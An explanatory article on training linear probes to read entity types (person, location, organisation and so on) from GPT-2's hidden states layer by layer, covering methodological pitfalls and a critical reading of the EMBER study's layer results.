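# Reading entity types from GPT-2's hidden states, layer by layer

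## GPT-2, entity types and linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recover some property of a text from a language model's internal vectors. One such property is entity type, the category of thing that a name denotes, such as a person, location or organisation. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, processes text in a stack of layers, and a researcher can train a separate probe on each layer's output. Probe accuracy usually climbs through the early layers and then levels off. A common summary is that the middle layers carry the most type information. Li and Subramani (2025), who probed 25 models including GPT-2, similarly say in their abstract that early layers capture syntax, middle layers "handle semantics and entity-level information", and later layers encode discourse.

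Identifying an entity's type requires context because the same name can refer to different things. In "She moved to New York", the name refers to a city. In "the New York Film Festival", it is the first half of an event's name. In "New York defeated Boston 99-97 in overtime", an example from *GPE Guidelines* (2005), a manual for people who label names by hand, it refers to a sports team, and annotators record it as an organisation. A probe can get all three right only if GPT-2 has mixed information from the surrounding words into the vectors for the name.

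### How a name passes through GPT-2

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced the model in 2019 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. Their vocabulary gives each common string its own token and splits rare strings into several. New York is two tokens, "New" and "York", and an unusual surname may be three or four. They trained the model only to predict the next token, using slightly more than 8 million web documents. The training used no entity labels, so any information about entity types that a probe finds is a by-product of learning to predict text.

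The model first looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token appears, and adds a second learned vector for the token's position. In the smallest GPT-2, these vectors have 768 numbers. Their sum is layer 0. The layer 0 vector for "York" in "New York" contains no information about "New", so it would be the same after "Duke of" if "York" were at the same position.

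A series of transformer blocks then updates the vectors. Each block has two parts, an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer (often called the MLP, for multilayer perceptron), and each part adds its output to what was there before. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, gives the general form for GPT-2 as x + SubLayer(LN(x)). For the token at position *i* in block ℓ, that makes two equations:

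$$u_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(\mathrm{LN}(h_1^{(\ell-1)}), \ldots, \mathrm{LN}(h_i^{(\ell-1)})\big)$$

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = u_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\mathrm{LN}(u_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Here *h* is the hidden state, GPT-2's vector for one token after a given layer, and *u* is the result between the two sublayers. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread.

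Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. In GPT-2 small it consists of twelve heads working in parallel. Each head computes a vector from "York" (the query) and compares it with vectors computed from "York" itself and from every earlier token (the keys). It turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one and uses them to average a third set of vectors (the values). The block joins the twelve results, of 64 numbers each, into one vector of 768, multiplies it by a matrix, and adds the product to the vector at "York". This is how information about "New" gets into the vector at "York".

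The MLP then works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smooth nonlinear function called GELU to each, and projects the result back to 768. It can combine information that attention has already brought to "York", but it cannot add more from the rest of the sentence.

Because both sublayers add and neither overwrites, the hidden state after layer ℓ is a running total. If *a* and *m* denote the attention and MLP outputs,

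$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\big)$$

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream and point out that information stays in it unless a later layer actively removes it. A probe on layer 6 measures the sum of the embedding and everything that blocks 1 to 6 added, not just block 6's contribution. Because information persists, if type is easy to read at layer 6, we should by default expect it to be fairly easy to read at layer 9 too. We would therefore expect roughly a plateau, and a real peak in the middle layers, with a fall after it, would need an explanation.

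Radford and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-2:

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Numbers per hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 12 | 768 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 |

The parameter counts come from a follow-up post OpenAI published six months after the first release. The original paper lists 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million, which OpenAI later attributed to an error. Both sets of figures still appear in the literature for the same models.

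### What the causal mask rules out

The attention equation above covers only positions 1 to *i*. GPT-2 has to predict the next token, so its designers blocked attention to later positions with a causal mask, which sets the attention weight from position *i* to any position *j* > *i* to zero in every head of every layer.

The hidden states at "York" are therefore identical in "New York Film Festival" and "New York is cold", as long as the text before the name is the same. No probe at that token can tell the two apart, at any layer and with any amount of training data. Popovič and Färber (2024), in *Embedded Named Entity Recognition using Probing Classifiers*, ran into this problem when they built a system that labels names while GPT-2 and similar models generate text. For a name of several tokens, they used the type predicted at the last token, here "Festival", where the model has processed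 the whole name. For the same reason, it is usually best to probe for entity types at the last token of a name.

The remedy does not help when the decisive words come after the name. Popovič and Färber's system labelled "Harry Potter" a person in "Harry Potter is a book title", but correctly labelled it a work of art in "The book is titled Harry Potter". The same problem affects the first name in the basketball-style score line about New York and Boston, because "New York" opens the sentence, before anything has indicated a game. A probe at "Boston" can use the preceding words "New York defeated".

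### Entity types and their labels

Most of the labels come from two hand-annotated collections. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, describes the older one, whose English part consists of Reuters news stories from 1996. Its four classes are person, location, organisation and miscellaneous. In the paper's example sentence, "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", "U.N." is an organisation, "Ekeus" a person and "Baghdad" a location. The English training set contains 7,140 locations, 6,600 persons, 6,321 organisations and 3,438 miscellaneous names. The miscellaneous class is a mix of names that don't fit the other three, including adjectives such as *Italian* and events such as the *1000 Lakes Rally*.

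The newer scheme is finer. LDC's *OntoNotes Release 5.0* (LDC is the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data) has eleven types of name:

- people, including fictional ones
- nationalities and religious or political groups
- facilities, such as airports and bridges
- organisations
- countries, cities and states, under the label GPE
- other locations, such as mountain ranges and rivers
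- products
- events
- works of art
- laws
- languages

OntoNotes also has seven types of value: dates, times, percentages, sums of money, quantities, ordinals and cardinals. New York the city is a location in CoNLL-2003 but a GPE in OntoNotes, and *Italian* moves from miscellaneous to the class for nationalities, so scores on the two schemes are not comparable. A percent sign is also almost enough to identify the type by itself, so a probe can score well on values like these without providing any evidence about names.

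Both sets of labels are open to dispute. *CleanCoNLL* (2023) cites an earlier audit that found errors in 3.8% of all CoNLL-2003 labels and 7.5% of those in the test portion. It also notes that annotators labelled some entities, including sports teams, inconsistently across the corpus. Such errors should lower the scores of all layers by similar amounts, and so affect a probe's absolute accuracy more than the shape of the curve.

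Named entity recognition, the task these collections were built for, involves finding the names in a text and assigning a type to each. A probe for entity type does only the second step, with the researcher supplying the boundaries of each name. Popovič and Färber used hidden states to assign types and attention weights to find boundaries, and found that locating the names was the main bottleneck. The score on the full task can therefore be poor even when the types are easy to read from the hidden states.

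### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name and its standard formula. Take a hidden state *h* with *d* numbers and a set of *K* entity types. The probe has a weight matrix *W*, with one row per type, and a vector *b* with one bias per type. It computes a score for each type and converts the scores into probabilities:

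$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b), \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{e^{\,w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\,w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

Statisticians know this as multinomial logistic regression. For the four CoNLL-2003 classes and GPT-2 small, it has 4 × 768 weights and 4 biases, or 3,076 parameters in all. Training adjusts these and leaves GPT-2 alone. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy loss, the average over *N* training names of the negative log probability that the probe gives to the correct type *y*:

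$$\mathcal{L}(W,b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \hat{p}_{y_n}(h_n)$$

Suppose the scores for "New York" are 3 for location, 1 for organisation and 0 for the other two types. The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. This name then adds 0.21 to the sum if the annotators marked it as a location, or 2.21 if they marked it as an organisation.

The probe is kept simple mainly because a large network on top of layer 0 could learn for itself how to combine clues into a type, and its accuracy would then reflect its own learning more than anything GPT-2 had done. Popovič and Färber give this as the reason why most recent studies choose simple and often linear probes. Their own type classifier has a hidden layer, with 4,096 units in its best version. This is sensible for the tool they were building, but it means their scores are not linear-probe scores. Even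 a linear probe can memorise a fair number of names from 768 numbers, so the restriction only reduces the problem.

Elhage and colleagues describe how every attention and MLP sublayer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear projection, if one sets layer normalisation aside. Later blocks could therefore pick out any type that a linear probe can, though this doesn't show that they do. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trains logistic regressions on every layer and treats them as a test of what the hidden states represent, regardless of whether the model uses it. A low score doesn't show that the type is absent either, since it may be present in a form that no linear boundary can separate.

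A more practical advantage is that training a linear probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. A difference between two layers' scores is therefore unlikely to come from an unlucky training run.

### One probe per layer

Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, which recognises objects in photographs, the probes' error fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. They found this regularity surprising because the training objective applies directly only to the final layer.

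We should not expect the same of GPT-2, because their probes predicted the categories that the network was trained to output. GPT-2 was trained to output the next token, and the type of the name it has just processed at most helps with that. Training therefore puts no comparable pressure on its last layers to make the type steadily easier to read.

In a layer sweep, the researcher trains and tests the same kind of probe separately at every layer, from the embedding output to the last block. This takes 13 probes for GPT-2 small and 49 for GPT-2 XL. Researchers still use the method routinely. For instance, *How Much is Left?* (2026) probes each layer of a 2025 model for information about how much text it has yet to write, and finds that the probes' error falls through the middle of the network and levels off in the upper third.

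Researchers compare layers across models of different sizes by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of blocks. Layer 6 of GPT-2 small and layer 24 of GPT-2 XL both have a relative depth of 0.5. If "the middle layers" means the central third, they are layers 4 to 8 in GPT-2 small and 16 to 32 in GPT-2 XL.

The layer with the highest score is called the best layer, but its lead over other layers can be very small. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a layer-by-layer test of two models in which the score peaked at layer 23 both times. In the smaller model the peak was 0.726, where 0.5 is chance, with an interval from 0.708 to 0.745 that overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. A run of layers with statistically indistinguishable scores is a plateau, and on a plateau the best layer may change with the next sample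 of names.

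## Running a layer sweep step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to plot the curve for GPT-2 small. This is an illustration, not a published experiment. The researcher takes 500 names from each of the four CoNLL-2003 classes, 2,000 in all, together with the text around them. The researcher puts 300 names from each class into a training set, 100 into a validation set and 100 into a test set, then runs GPT-2 once on every text and saves one hidden state per name from each of layers 0 to 12. That gives 13 sets of 2,000 vectors, or about 20 million numbers. Each set gets its own probe with 3,076 parameters.

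A layer sweep takes little enough computation to run on a laptop. The difficult part is a series of choices that seem routine. A choice that lowers accuracy by two points at every layer doesn't change the shape of the accuracy curve, so it matters little for a claim about middle layers. Choices that help some layers more than others are more worrying because they can change that shape.

### Names and their contexts

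The researcher can put every name into the same template, such as "They talked about Baghdad", or keep each name in the sentence where it occurred. With a template, the words before the name are the same for all four types, so they cannot help the probe. The curve then shows how well the probe can read the type from the name alone at each layer, and we expect it to level off early, once attention has combined the pieces of the name. In natural sentences, words before the name, such as "in" or "official", also give clues. If some names are ambiguous without those clues, the curve should keep rising while the blocks are still adding information from them.

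In natural sentences, a probe can also gain some accuracy from token position alone. The layer 0 vector includes a vector for the token's position, which helps the probe if, for example, persons tend to come earlier in the texts than locations. This raises accuracy at the start of the sweep and makes the later gain look smaller. Matching the positions of the four types avoids the problem.

Each name should appear in only one of the training, validation and test sets (a name-disjoint split), and so should each text. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, split their data by text in a study of how models retrieve items from a list. Each prompt supplied 20 hidden states. They trained their probes on 1,000 prompts and tested them on a different 1,000, so no hidden state in the test set came from a text used in training.

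### From text to tokens

GPT-2's tokeniser treats a space as part of the word that follows it, so a name at the start of a text, with no space before it, gets a different token from the same name in mid-sentence. The GPT-2 page for Hugging Face's transformers library gives the example of "Hello", which is token 15496 without a space and 18435 with one. The two tokens have separate embeddings, so if one type of name opens texts more often than the others, the missing space becomes another clue to entity type at layer 0.

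The library has an option to add the missing space, but according to its documentation, GPT-2 did not train on text in this form and may perform worse. A related option, for text already split into words, puts a space before every word. CoNLL-2003 comes in this form and counts commas and full stops as words, so they get a space too. Such spacing is rare on the web, so it is safer to restore the ordinary spacing first and then use character positions to find which tokens belong to each name.

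Mistakes are also easy to make when the researcher processes several texts at once and fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. The documentation recommends padding on the right, because GPT-2 gives each position its own vector and padding on the left would shift the real words to later positions. But with padding on the right, a script that takes the last vector in each row will probe padding instead of the last word for every text except the longest.

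### Which token to probe

The researcher now has to reduce each name to one vector. For a name of *m* tokens, the choices are the first token, the name-final token or the average over the name:

$$\bar{h}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

For names of a single token, all three are the same. For longer names they give different curves.

Probe accuracy should be lower at every layer for the first token of "New York" than for the last, because the causal mask hides "York" from the first token. At the last token, the layer 0 vector contains only "York", and the first blocks can add information about "New". Part of the early rise in accuracy at the last token therefore comes from GPT-2 combining the two tokens.

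Averaging the token vectors combines "New" and "York" at layer 0, so the curve starts higher and climbs less, even though GPT-2's computation is unchanged. At later layers, averaging may also flatten the curve by diluting the name's final vector with vectors from tokens where the name was still incomplete. A study that averages and one that uses the last token can therefore reach different conclusions about how much the early layers contribute, even if the model behaves identically in both.

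The illustrative design uses the last token of the name. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) instead picked the token position for each model using held-out examples. This is reasonable if the aim is the best possible probe. In a layer sweep, it is better to use the same position at every layer, because otherwise a difference between two layers may come from the change of token.

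Using the last token of each name can cause a problem with company names, which often end in "Inc." or "Corp." If the annotators counted the full stop as part of the name, the probe's input may be the hidden state of the full stop, which is already a strong hint of an organisation at layer 0. The researcher can drop the final full stop from all names, or check how much the scores depend on names that have one.

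### Names at the start of a text

The first token of a text needs separate treatment because its hidden states are unlike any others. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) examines why GPT-2 small directs so much attention to the first position. In 40-token texts, the tokens in the second half gave that position 56% of their attention on average across most of the network. The paper traces this partly to the first block's MLP, which turns the vector for position 1 into very large values in a few coordinates. Replacing that position vector with the one for position 2 reduced the share to 1.7%, while setting the first token's embedding to zero left it at 56%.

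The large values therefore come from the position, regardless of the word. "Baghdad" and "Ekeus" at the start of a text would have hidden states that differ little relative to their size. Those hidden states would also contain no context, since the first token can attend only to itself.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports the same kind of extreme values at the first position in the intermediate layers of nearly all the language models it examines. Accuracy on a data set with many names at the start of texts could therefore drop, particularly in the middle layers. The paper also finds that full stops and newlines can develop similar values, which is another reason to be careful with "Inc."

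The simplest way to keep a name out of the first position, where GPT-2's vector is unusual, is to put some text before it. Another is to begin each text with GPT-2's end-of-text token. The library doesn't add this token by default, so two researchers using the same sentences may not realize that only one of them has included it. Averaging over the name's tokens makes the problem worse. If "New York" opens the text, half of the average comes from the unusual vector at "New".

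### Extracting and numbering the layers

A single option makes the library return all the hidden states. For GPT-2 small it returns a list of 13 entries, the first for the embeddings and one more for each block. Programmers count from zero, however, so the twelve blocks themselves have the numbers 0 to 11:

| Entry in the list | Contents | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | sum of token and position embeddings | 0 |
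| 1 | output of block 0 in the code | 1 |
| 6 | output of block 5 in the code | 6 |
| 11 | output of block 10 in the code | 11 |
| 12 | output of block 11 in the code, after a final normalisation | 12 |

If one researcher takes entry 6 from the list and another records the output of block 6 directly, both may write "layer 6", but the second has measured what the first would call layer 7. One layer is 8% of the depth in GPT-2 small, enough to move the best layer into or out of the middle third, but only 2% in GPT-2 XL. Researchers seldom state which numbering they use. Ran-Milo and colleagues report on layers 4 to 11 and add that this leaves out the first three layers and the last, which implies that they count blocks from 1.

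The last row of the table poses a more serious problem, because GPT-2 applies one more layer normalisation after its final block, just before it predicts the next token. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, which comes from an older release, the program saves the vectors before each block runs, then saves the thirteenth entry after the final normalisation, so that entry is the only one the final normalisation has changed. The current documentation for GPT-2 describes the list only as the embedding output plus the output of each layer, but Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, a page for all the library's models, warns that some of them normalise the last hidden state before returning it.

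The normalisation has the form

$$\mathrm{LN}_f(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mathrm{mean}(h)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(h) + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

where the mean and variance are over the 768 numbers of one vector, ε is a small constant, and γ and β are learned vectors that are the same for every token. A linear probe can compensate for γ and β by changing its weights and biases. It can't compensate for the division, because each vector has its own divisor. Layer 12 thus receives a treatment that layers 0 to 11 do not, and a sudden rise or drop at the last point of a curve may be due to this alone.

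To check a given version of the library, the researcher can record the last block's output directly and compare it with the thirteenth entry. If they differ, the researcher can treat all 13 layers alike either by using the raw output for layer 12 or by applying the same normalisation, without γ and β, to every layer. One argument for the second option is that every attention and MLP sublayer also receives normalised vectors.

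### Standardising the vectors

The norm of the hidden states grows with depth, as each block adds its output to the running total. In GPT-2 XL, the norm increases by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, which compounds to a factor of almost five. In GPT-2 small, the rate of growth increases with depth. Neither pattern holds at the first token position.

Longer vectors don't contain more information about type, but they change how a probe trains. With only 1,200 training names in 768 dimensions, a probe without restrictions can usually fit its training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights to the cross-entropy loss:

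$$J(W,b) = \mathcal{L}(W,b) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of all the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the vectors at a late layer are the same as those at an early layer, only *c* times as long. The late probe can make identical predictions with weights *W*/*c*, and its penalty is then

$$\lambda \left\lVert \frac{W}{c} \right\rVert^2 = \frac{\lambda}{c^2}\lVert W \rVert^2$$

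A fixed λ is therefore *c*² times weaker at the late layer. With the growth in GPT-2 XL, it is about 24 times weaker at layer 41 than at layer 5.

Using the same penalty λ at every layer can produce a false peak in the middle layers. λ may be too strong for the short vectors of the early layers, so their probes underfit, and too weak for the long vectors of the late layers, so their probes overfit. Both groups then score too low, and the middle layers stand out only because λ suits them.

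Studies that add vectors to hidden states to change a model's behaviour face the same problem. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this at each of the 28 layers of a Qwen model. They scaled the added vector so that its length was the same fraction of the average hidden state's length at every layer.

For probes, the usual solution is to standardise each of the 768 coordinates separately at each layer:

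$$z_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The mean μ and standard deviation σ come from the training names only, so that the test names play no part in fitting the probe. Standardising gives every coordinate a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the training names, so the average squared length of the training vectors is 768 at every layer and no longer grows from layer to layer. It also cancels the effect of γ and β in the final normalisation, but not the division, which differs from vector to vector.

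Standardising also helps because some coordinates are much larger than the rest. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, shows that GPT-2 small has outlier coordinates that stay the same across blocks and tokens. On raw vectors, the penalty favours these coordinates, because a small weight on a large number has as much effect as a large weight on a small one. The probe then relies on a handful of coordinates and neglects others that may encode the entity type.

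Standardising doesn't fix the extreme values of text-initial names, so those names should be removed first. Suppose a coordinate varies by about 1 among ordinary names but equals 1,000 for the 2% of names that open a text. The standard deviation over all names is then 140, and after dividing by it, the ordinary names differ by less than a hundredth. Any type information in that coordinate becomes nearly useless to a penalised probe.

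*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) shows how to test whether such choices matter. In one of its unmodified models, the largest value in any coordinate was 17,536, at the first token in layer 8. The study trained its probes on raw and on standardised hidden states, with and without the first position. It also varied the length of training, from one pass through the data to as many as five at a lower learning rate. A short run may stop far from the minimum, even though the problem is convex. Progress is slow on raw vectors with very uneven coordinates, and how slow depends on the layer.

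### Setting the penalty

Even after standardising, the best penalty can differ between layers, for example because the coordinates overlap more at some layers than at others. In the illustrative design, the researcher tries seven values of λ from 0.00001 to 10, each ten times the one before, so the 13 layers need 91 probes. For each layer, the researcher keeps the value with the lowest loss on the 400 validation names. If the best value is the largest or smallest of the seven, the range was too narrow.

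*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses C = 1.0 at every layer, with a single 80/20 train/test split. In common software, C is the inverse of the penalty's strength and multiplies the loss summed over all *N* training examples, which corresponds to λ = 1/(2*CN*). For 1,200 names, C = 1.0 means a λ of about 0.0004, and the penalty gets weaker as names are added. Reproducing a probe therefore requires knowing the size of the training set as well as C.

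Gilg and colleagues were more careful when they trained probes to predict how strongly a model prefers one task to another. Of their 6,000 tasks, they used 4,000 to fit the probe, 1,000 to choose the penalty and a separate 1,000 for the final test. A fixed penalty is simpler and needs no validation data, and it may give much the same curve if the researcher has standardised the vectors. But the only way to know is to try several values, which takes very little compute for a probe this small.

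### Scoring the probes

In the illustrative design, each type makes up a quarter of the test set, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Accuracy, the share of names whose type the probe predicts correctly, is therefore a fair measure. Enouen and Galhotra could also use accuracy because their probes predicted an item's place in a list of 20, and every place occurred equally often.

Natural text is less even. In the CoNLL-2003 training set, a probe that always answered "location" would be right 30% of the time, and only 15% of the names are miscellaneous. Accuracy then depends mostly on the common types. Macro-F1 gives each type equal weight. For type *k*, let TP be the number of names that the probe correctly assigns to it, FP the number that it wrongly assigns to it and FN the number that it misses. Then

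$$F_{1,k} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}_k}{2\,\mathrm{TP}_k + \mathrm{FP}_k + \mathrm{FN}_k}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_{1,k}$$

An invented test set contains 300 locations, 280 persons, 270 organisations and 150 miscellaneous names. At layer 2, the probe classifies the first three types correctly but labels every miscellaneous name as an organisation. At layer 6, it also classifies half of the miscellaneous names correctly.

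| | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 85.0% | 0.70 |
| Layer 6 | 92.5% | 0.89 |

Accuracy makes most of its gain by layer 2, but macro-F1 still rises a good deal after that. If rare types become readable later than common ones, the layer where the curve seems to level off will depend on the metric. It is best to report both metrics, along with the F1 score of each type, which shows which types account for the difference.

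The researcher should compute the test scores only once, after fixing everything else, including the choice of best layer. The highest of 13 noisy test scores is likely to be high partly by luck, so the researcher should use the validation names to choose the layer and then report that layer's score on the test names. Gilg and colleagues also selected their layer on held-out data.

### Plotting the curve

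The plot should start at layer 0 so that readers can see how much of the accuracy was available before any block had run. A second horizontal scale can show relative depth. If the vertical scale runs only from 88% to 92%, a nearly flat curve will appear to rise and fall steeply.

With 400 test names, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so differences of a point or two between neighbouring layers mean little without a significance test. Repeating the whole procedure with new random splits shows how much the scores vary. Enouen and Galhotra ran their procedure eight times and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 points, but they had 20,000 test vectors in each run, so scores from the illustrative design would vary much more.

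For someone else to reproduce the curve, the researcher has to state:

- the size of GPT-2 and the version of the software
- the source of the names and labels, the number of each type, and how the names and texts were divided
- the text before each name, and the treatment of names that open a text
- the token probed, or the method of averaging
- whether layer 0 is the embedding output, and whether the last layer has had the final normalisation
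- the method of standardising, the penalties tried, the rule for choosing among them and the rule for ending training
- the metric, the score from guessing, the number of runs and the margin of error at each layer

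## Entity-type accuracy by depth in GPT-2

The most detailed results on entity types in GPT-2 come from EMBER (Embedded Named Entity Recognition), Popovič and Färber's system for labelling names. They built it as a practical tool rather than to study where GPT-2 stores type information, so most of their layer results are in the appendices. Their probe is also nonlinear, which affects how to interpret its accuracy across layers.

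### The EMBER probe

Popovič and Färber froze the weights of seven models: GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and four sizes of Pythia. They trained and tested probes for each model on both CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes 5.

The typing probe takes the hidden state of a token at one layer and predicts whether the token begins a name of a given type, continues one, or lies outside any name. This gives 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 possible labels for the four CoNLL-2003 types and 37 for all 18 OntoNotes types. The probe trains on every token, including the large majority that belong to no name. EMBER types a whole name using the prediction at its last token.

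Between the hidden state and the labels, the probe has one hidden layer of its own:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Popovič and Färber tried hidden layers of 32, 1,024 and 4,096 units, and the largest gave the best results in all their experiments. For GPT-2 small and CoNLL-2003, a probe of that size has about 3.2 million parameters, roughly a thousand times the linear probe's 3,076.

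EMBER's probe can learn, for example, that two clues together indicate an organisation even though neither does alone. A linear probe can only add the clues up, so it needs a layer where GPT-2 has already combined them. We should therefore expect EMBER's probe to have its largest advantage in the early layers, with accuracy that starts higher and rises less with depth than a linear probe's.

### Typing names and finding them

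Popovič and Färber report typing scores for names whose boundaries they supplied, and separate scores for the full task of finding names and typing them:

| Model | Typing only, CoNLL-2003 | Typing only, OntoNotes 5 | Full task, CoNLL-2003 | Full task, OntoNotes 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 93.99% | 92.03% | 78.94% | 71.89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 95.46% | 92.73% | 85.14% | 79.26% |
| GPT-J 6B | 96.25% | 93.45% | 83.68% | 76.70% |
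| Pythia 410M | 94.98% | 92.75% | 81.67% | 76.54% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.59% | 93.08% | 82.27% | 76.59% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 95.93% | 92.86% | 84.63% | 79.09% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 96.38% | 93.02% | 83.90% | 78.85% |

These are all micro-F1 scores, which pool the names of all types before computing F1. In the typing-only columns, micro-F1 equals accuracy as long as the probe assigns a type to every name, because each mistake then counts as one false positive for the wrong type and one false negative for the correct type.

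Only the typing-only scores bear on how readable entity types are. GPT-2 small's 71.89% on OntoNotes looks poor, but the same model gets 92.03% when it doesn't have to find the names. Most of the difference comes from names that EMBER misses altogether: on the full OntoNotes task with GPT-2 small, its recall is 62% and its precision 85%. (The comparison is slightly uneven, since the typing scores come from validation data and the full-task scores from test data.)

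Model size makes little difference to entity typing. The weakest and strongest models are 2.4 points apart on CoNLL-2003 and 1.4 on OntoNotes. On CoNLL-2003, the score rises with every increase in the length of the hidden state, from 768 numbers in GPT-2 small to 4,096 in the two largest models, and Popovič and Färber consider this length the main factor. But a longer hidden state also gives the probe more weights to train, which may explain part of the improvement.

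The choice of test names matters far more. With GPT-2 XL, typing reaches 98.89% on BC5CDR, a collection of biomedical texts that mention chemicals and diseases, but only 61.08% on WNUT2017, a collection of new and emerging names. The height of a layer curve therefore depends heavily on the test names, and its shape is more likely to generalize.

### The curve for GPT-2 XL

Popovič and Färber plot typing F1 against layer for GPT-2 XL, with one curve for each dataset. They describe "a clear trend" of earlier layers being less suitable for typing, so for their experiments with only a few labelled examples, they took hidden states from two thirds of the way through each model.

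The vertical axis of Popovič and Färber's plot runs from 86% to 96%, so even the worst layers type most names correctly, and depth adds at most about ten points of accuracy. Their definition numbers the hidden states from 1, so the curve probably omits the embedding output. If so, it also omits the first block's contribution, which could be a good part of the early rise.

Popovič and Färber draw a conclusion only about the early layers. They do not claim that accuracy is higher in the middle layers than in the late ones, so a curve that rises and then stays flat to the end would fit their description as well as one that peaks in the middle.

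### Which layers the search selected

For the full task, Popovič and Färber let a search over training settings choose the layer for the typing probe. In relative depth, the selected layers are:

| Model | Layers | Selected, CoNLL-2003 | Relative depth | Selected, OntoNotes 5 | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 12 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 36 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.63 |
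| GPT-J 6B | 28 | 12 | 0.43 | 16 | 0.57 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 15 | 0.63 | 14 | 0.58 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 18 | 0.75 | 16 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 21 | 0.66 | 17 | 0.53 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 22 | 0.69 | 19 | 0.59 |

Thirteen of the fourteen have a relative depth between 0.43 and 0.75, which at first sight supports the claim about middle layers well. More recently, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found a similar range when it used linear decoding to read attributes such as a person's birthplace or occupation from the hidden states of pretrained models. Performance rose through the middle layers and then levelled off, with the best layer roughly 50–80% of the way through.

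However, "middle" describes these layers only loosely, since all but one of the fourteen are in the second half of the model. If the middle layers are the central third, four of the fourteen are outside it and two more are exactly on its upper boundary. For GPT-2, only two of the four selected layers are in the central third.

Going from CoNLL-2003 to the finer OntoNotes types moves the selected layer later in GPT-2 small, from 8 to 12, but earlier in GPT-2 XL, from 36 to 30. A plateau in accuracy across layers explains this more easily than finer types needing more processing, which should move the selected layer later in both models. On a plateau, small accidental differences decide which layer scores highest.

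We can estimate how large such accidents are. The CoNLL-2003 validation set has 5,942 names, so a score near 95.5% has a margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.955 \times 0.045}{5942}} \approx 0.005$$

or half a point. Testing all layers on the same names makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise than this, but the search adds noise of its own. With three sizes of hidden layer and three learning rates, there are nine combinations per layer even before counting batch sizes. If Popovič and Färber tried all of them at every layer of GPT-2 XL, the selected layer belongs to the winner among at least 432 probes, and the winner of so many close contests probably owes something to luck.

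There is a further reason to doubt the selection of layer 12 for GPT-2 small, the only model whose last layer was selected. Popovič and Färber ran their models with Hugging Face's library, which applies GPT-2's final normalisation only to the last entry in its list of hidden states. If they took their vectors from that list, they compared normalised vectors from layer 12 with vectors from the other eleven layers that lacked this normalisation.

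The selected layers may not be the best ones for typing alone. In the version of EMBER that produced the full-task scores, the typing probe also helps decide whether a token belongs to a name, so a search that maximises the full-task score would favour a layer that works well for both tasks.

### Linear probes for entity type

No published study appears to have carefully tested a strictly linear probe for entity type across GPT-2's layers. Li and Subramani trained linear classifiers on every layer of three sizes of GPT-2, but these predicted a word's dictionary form and inflection, not its entity type.

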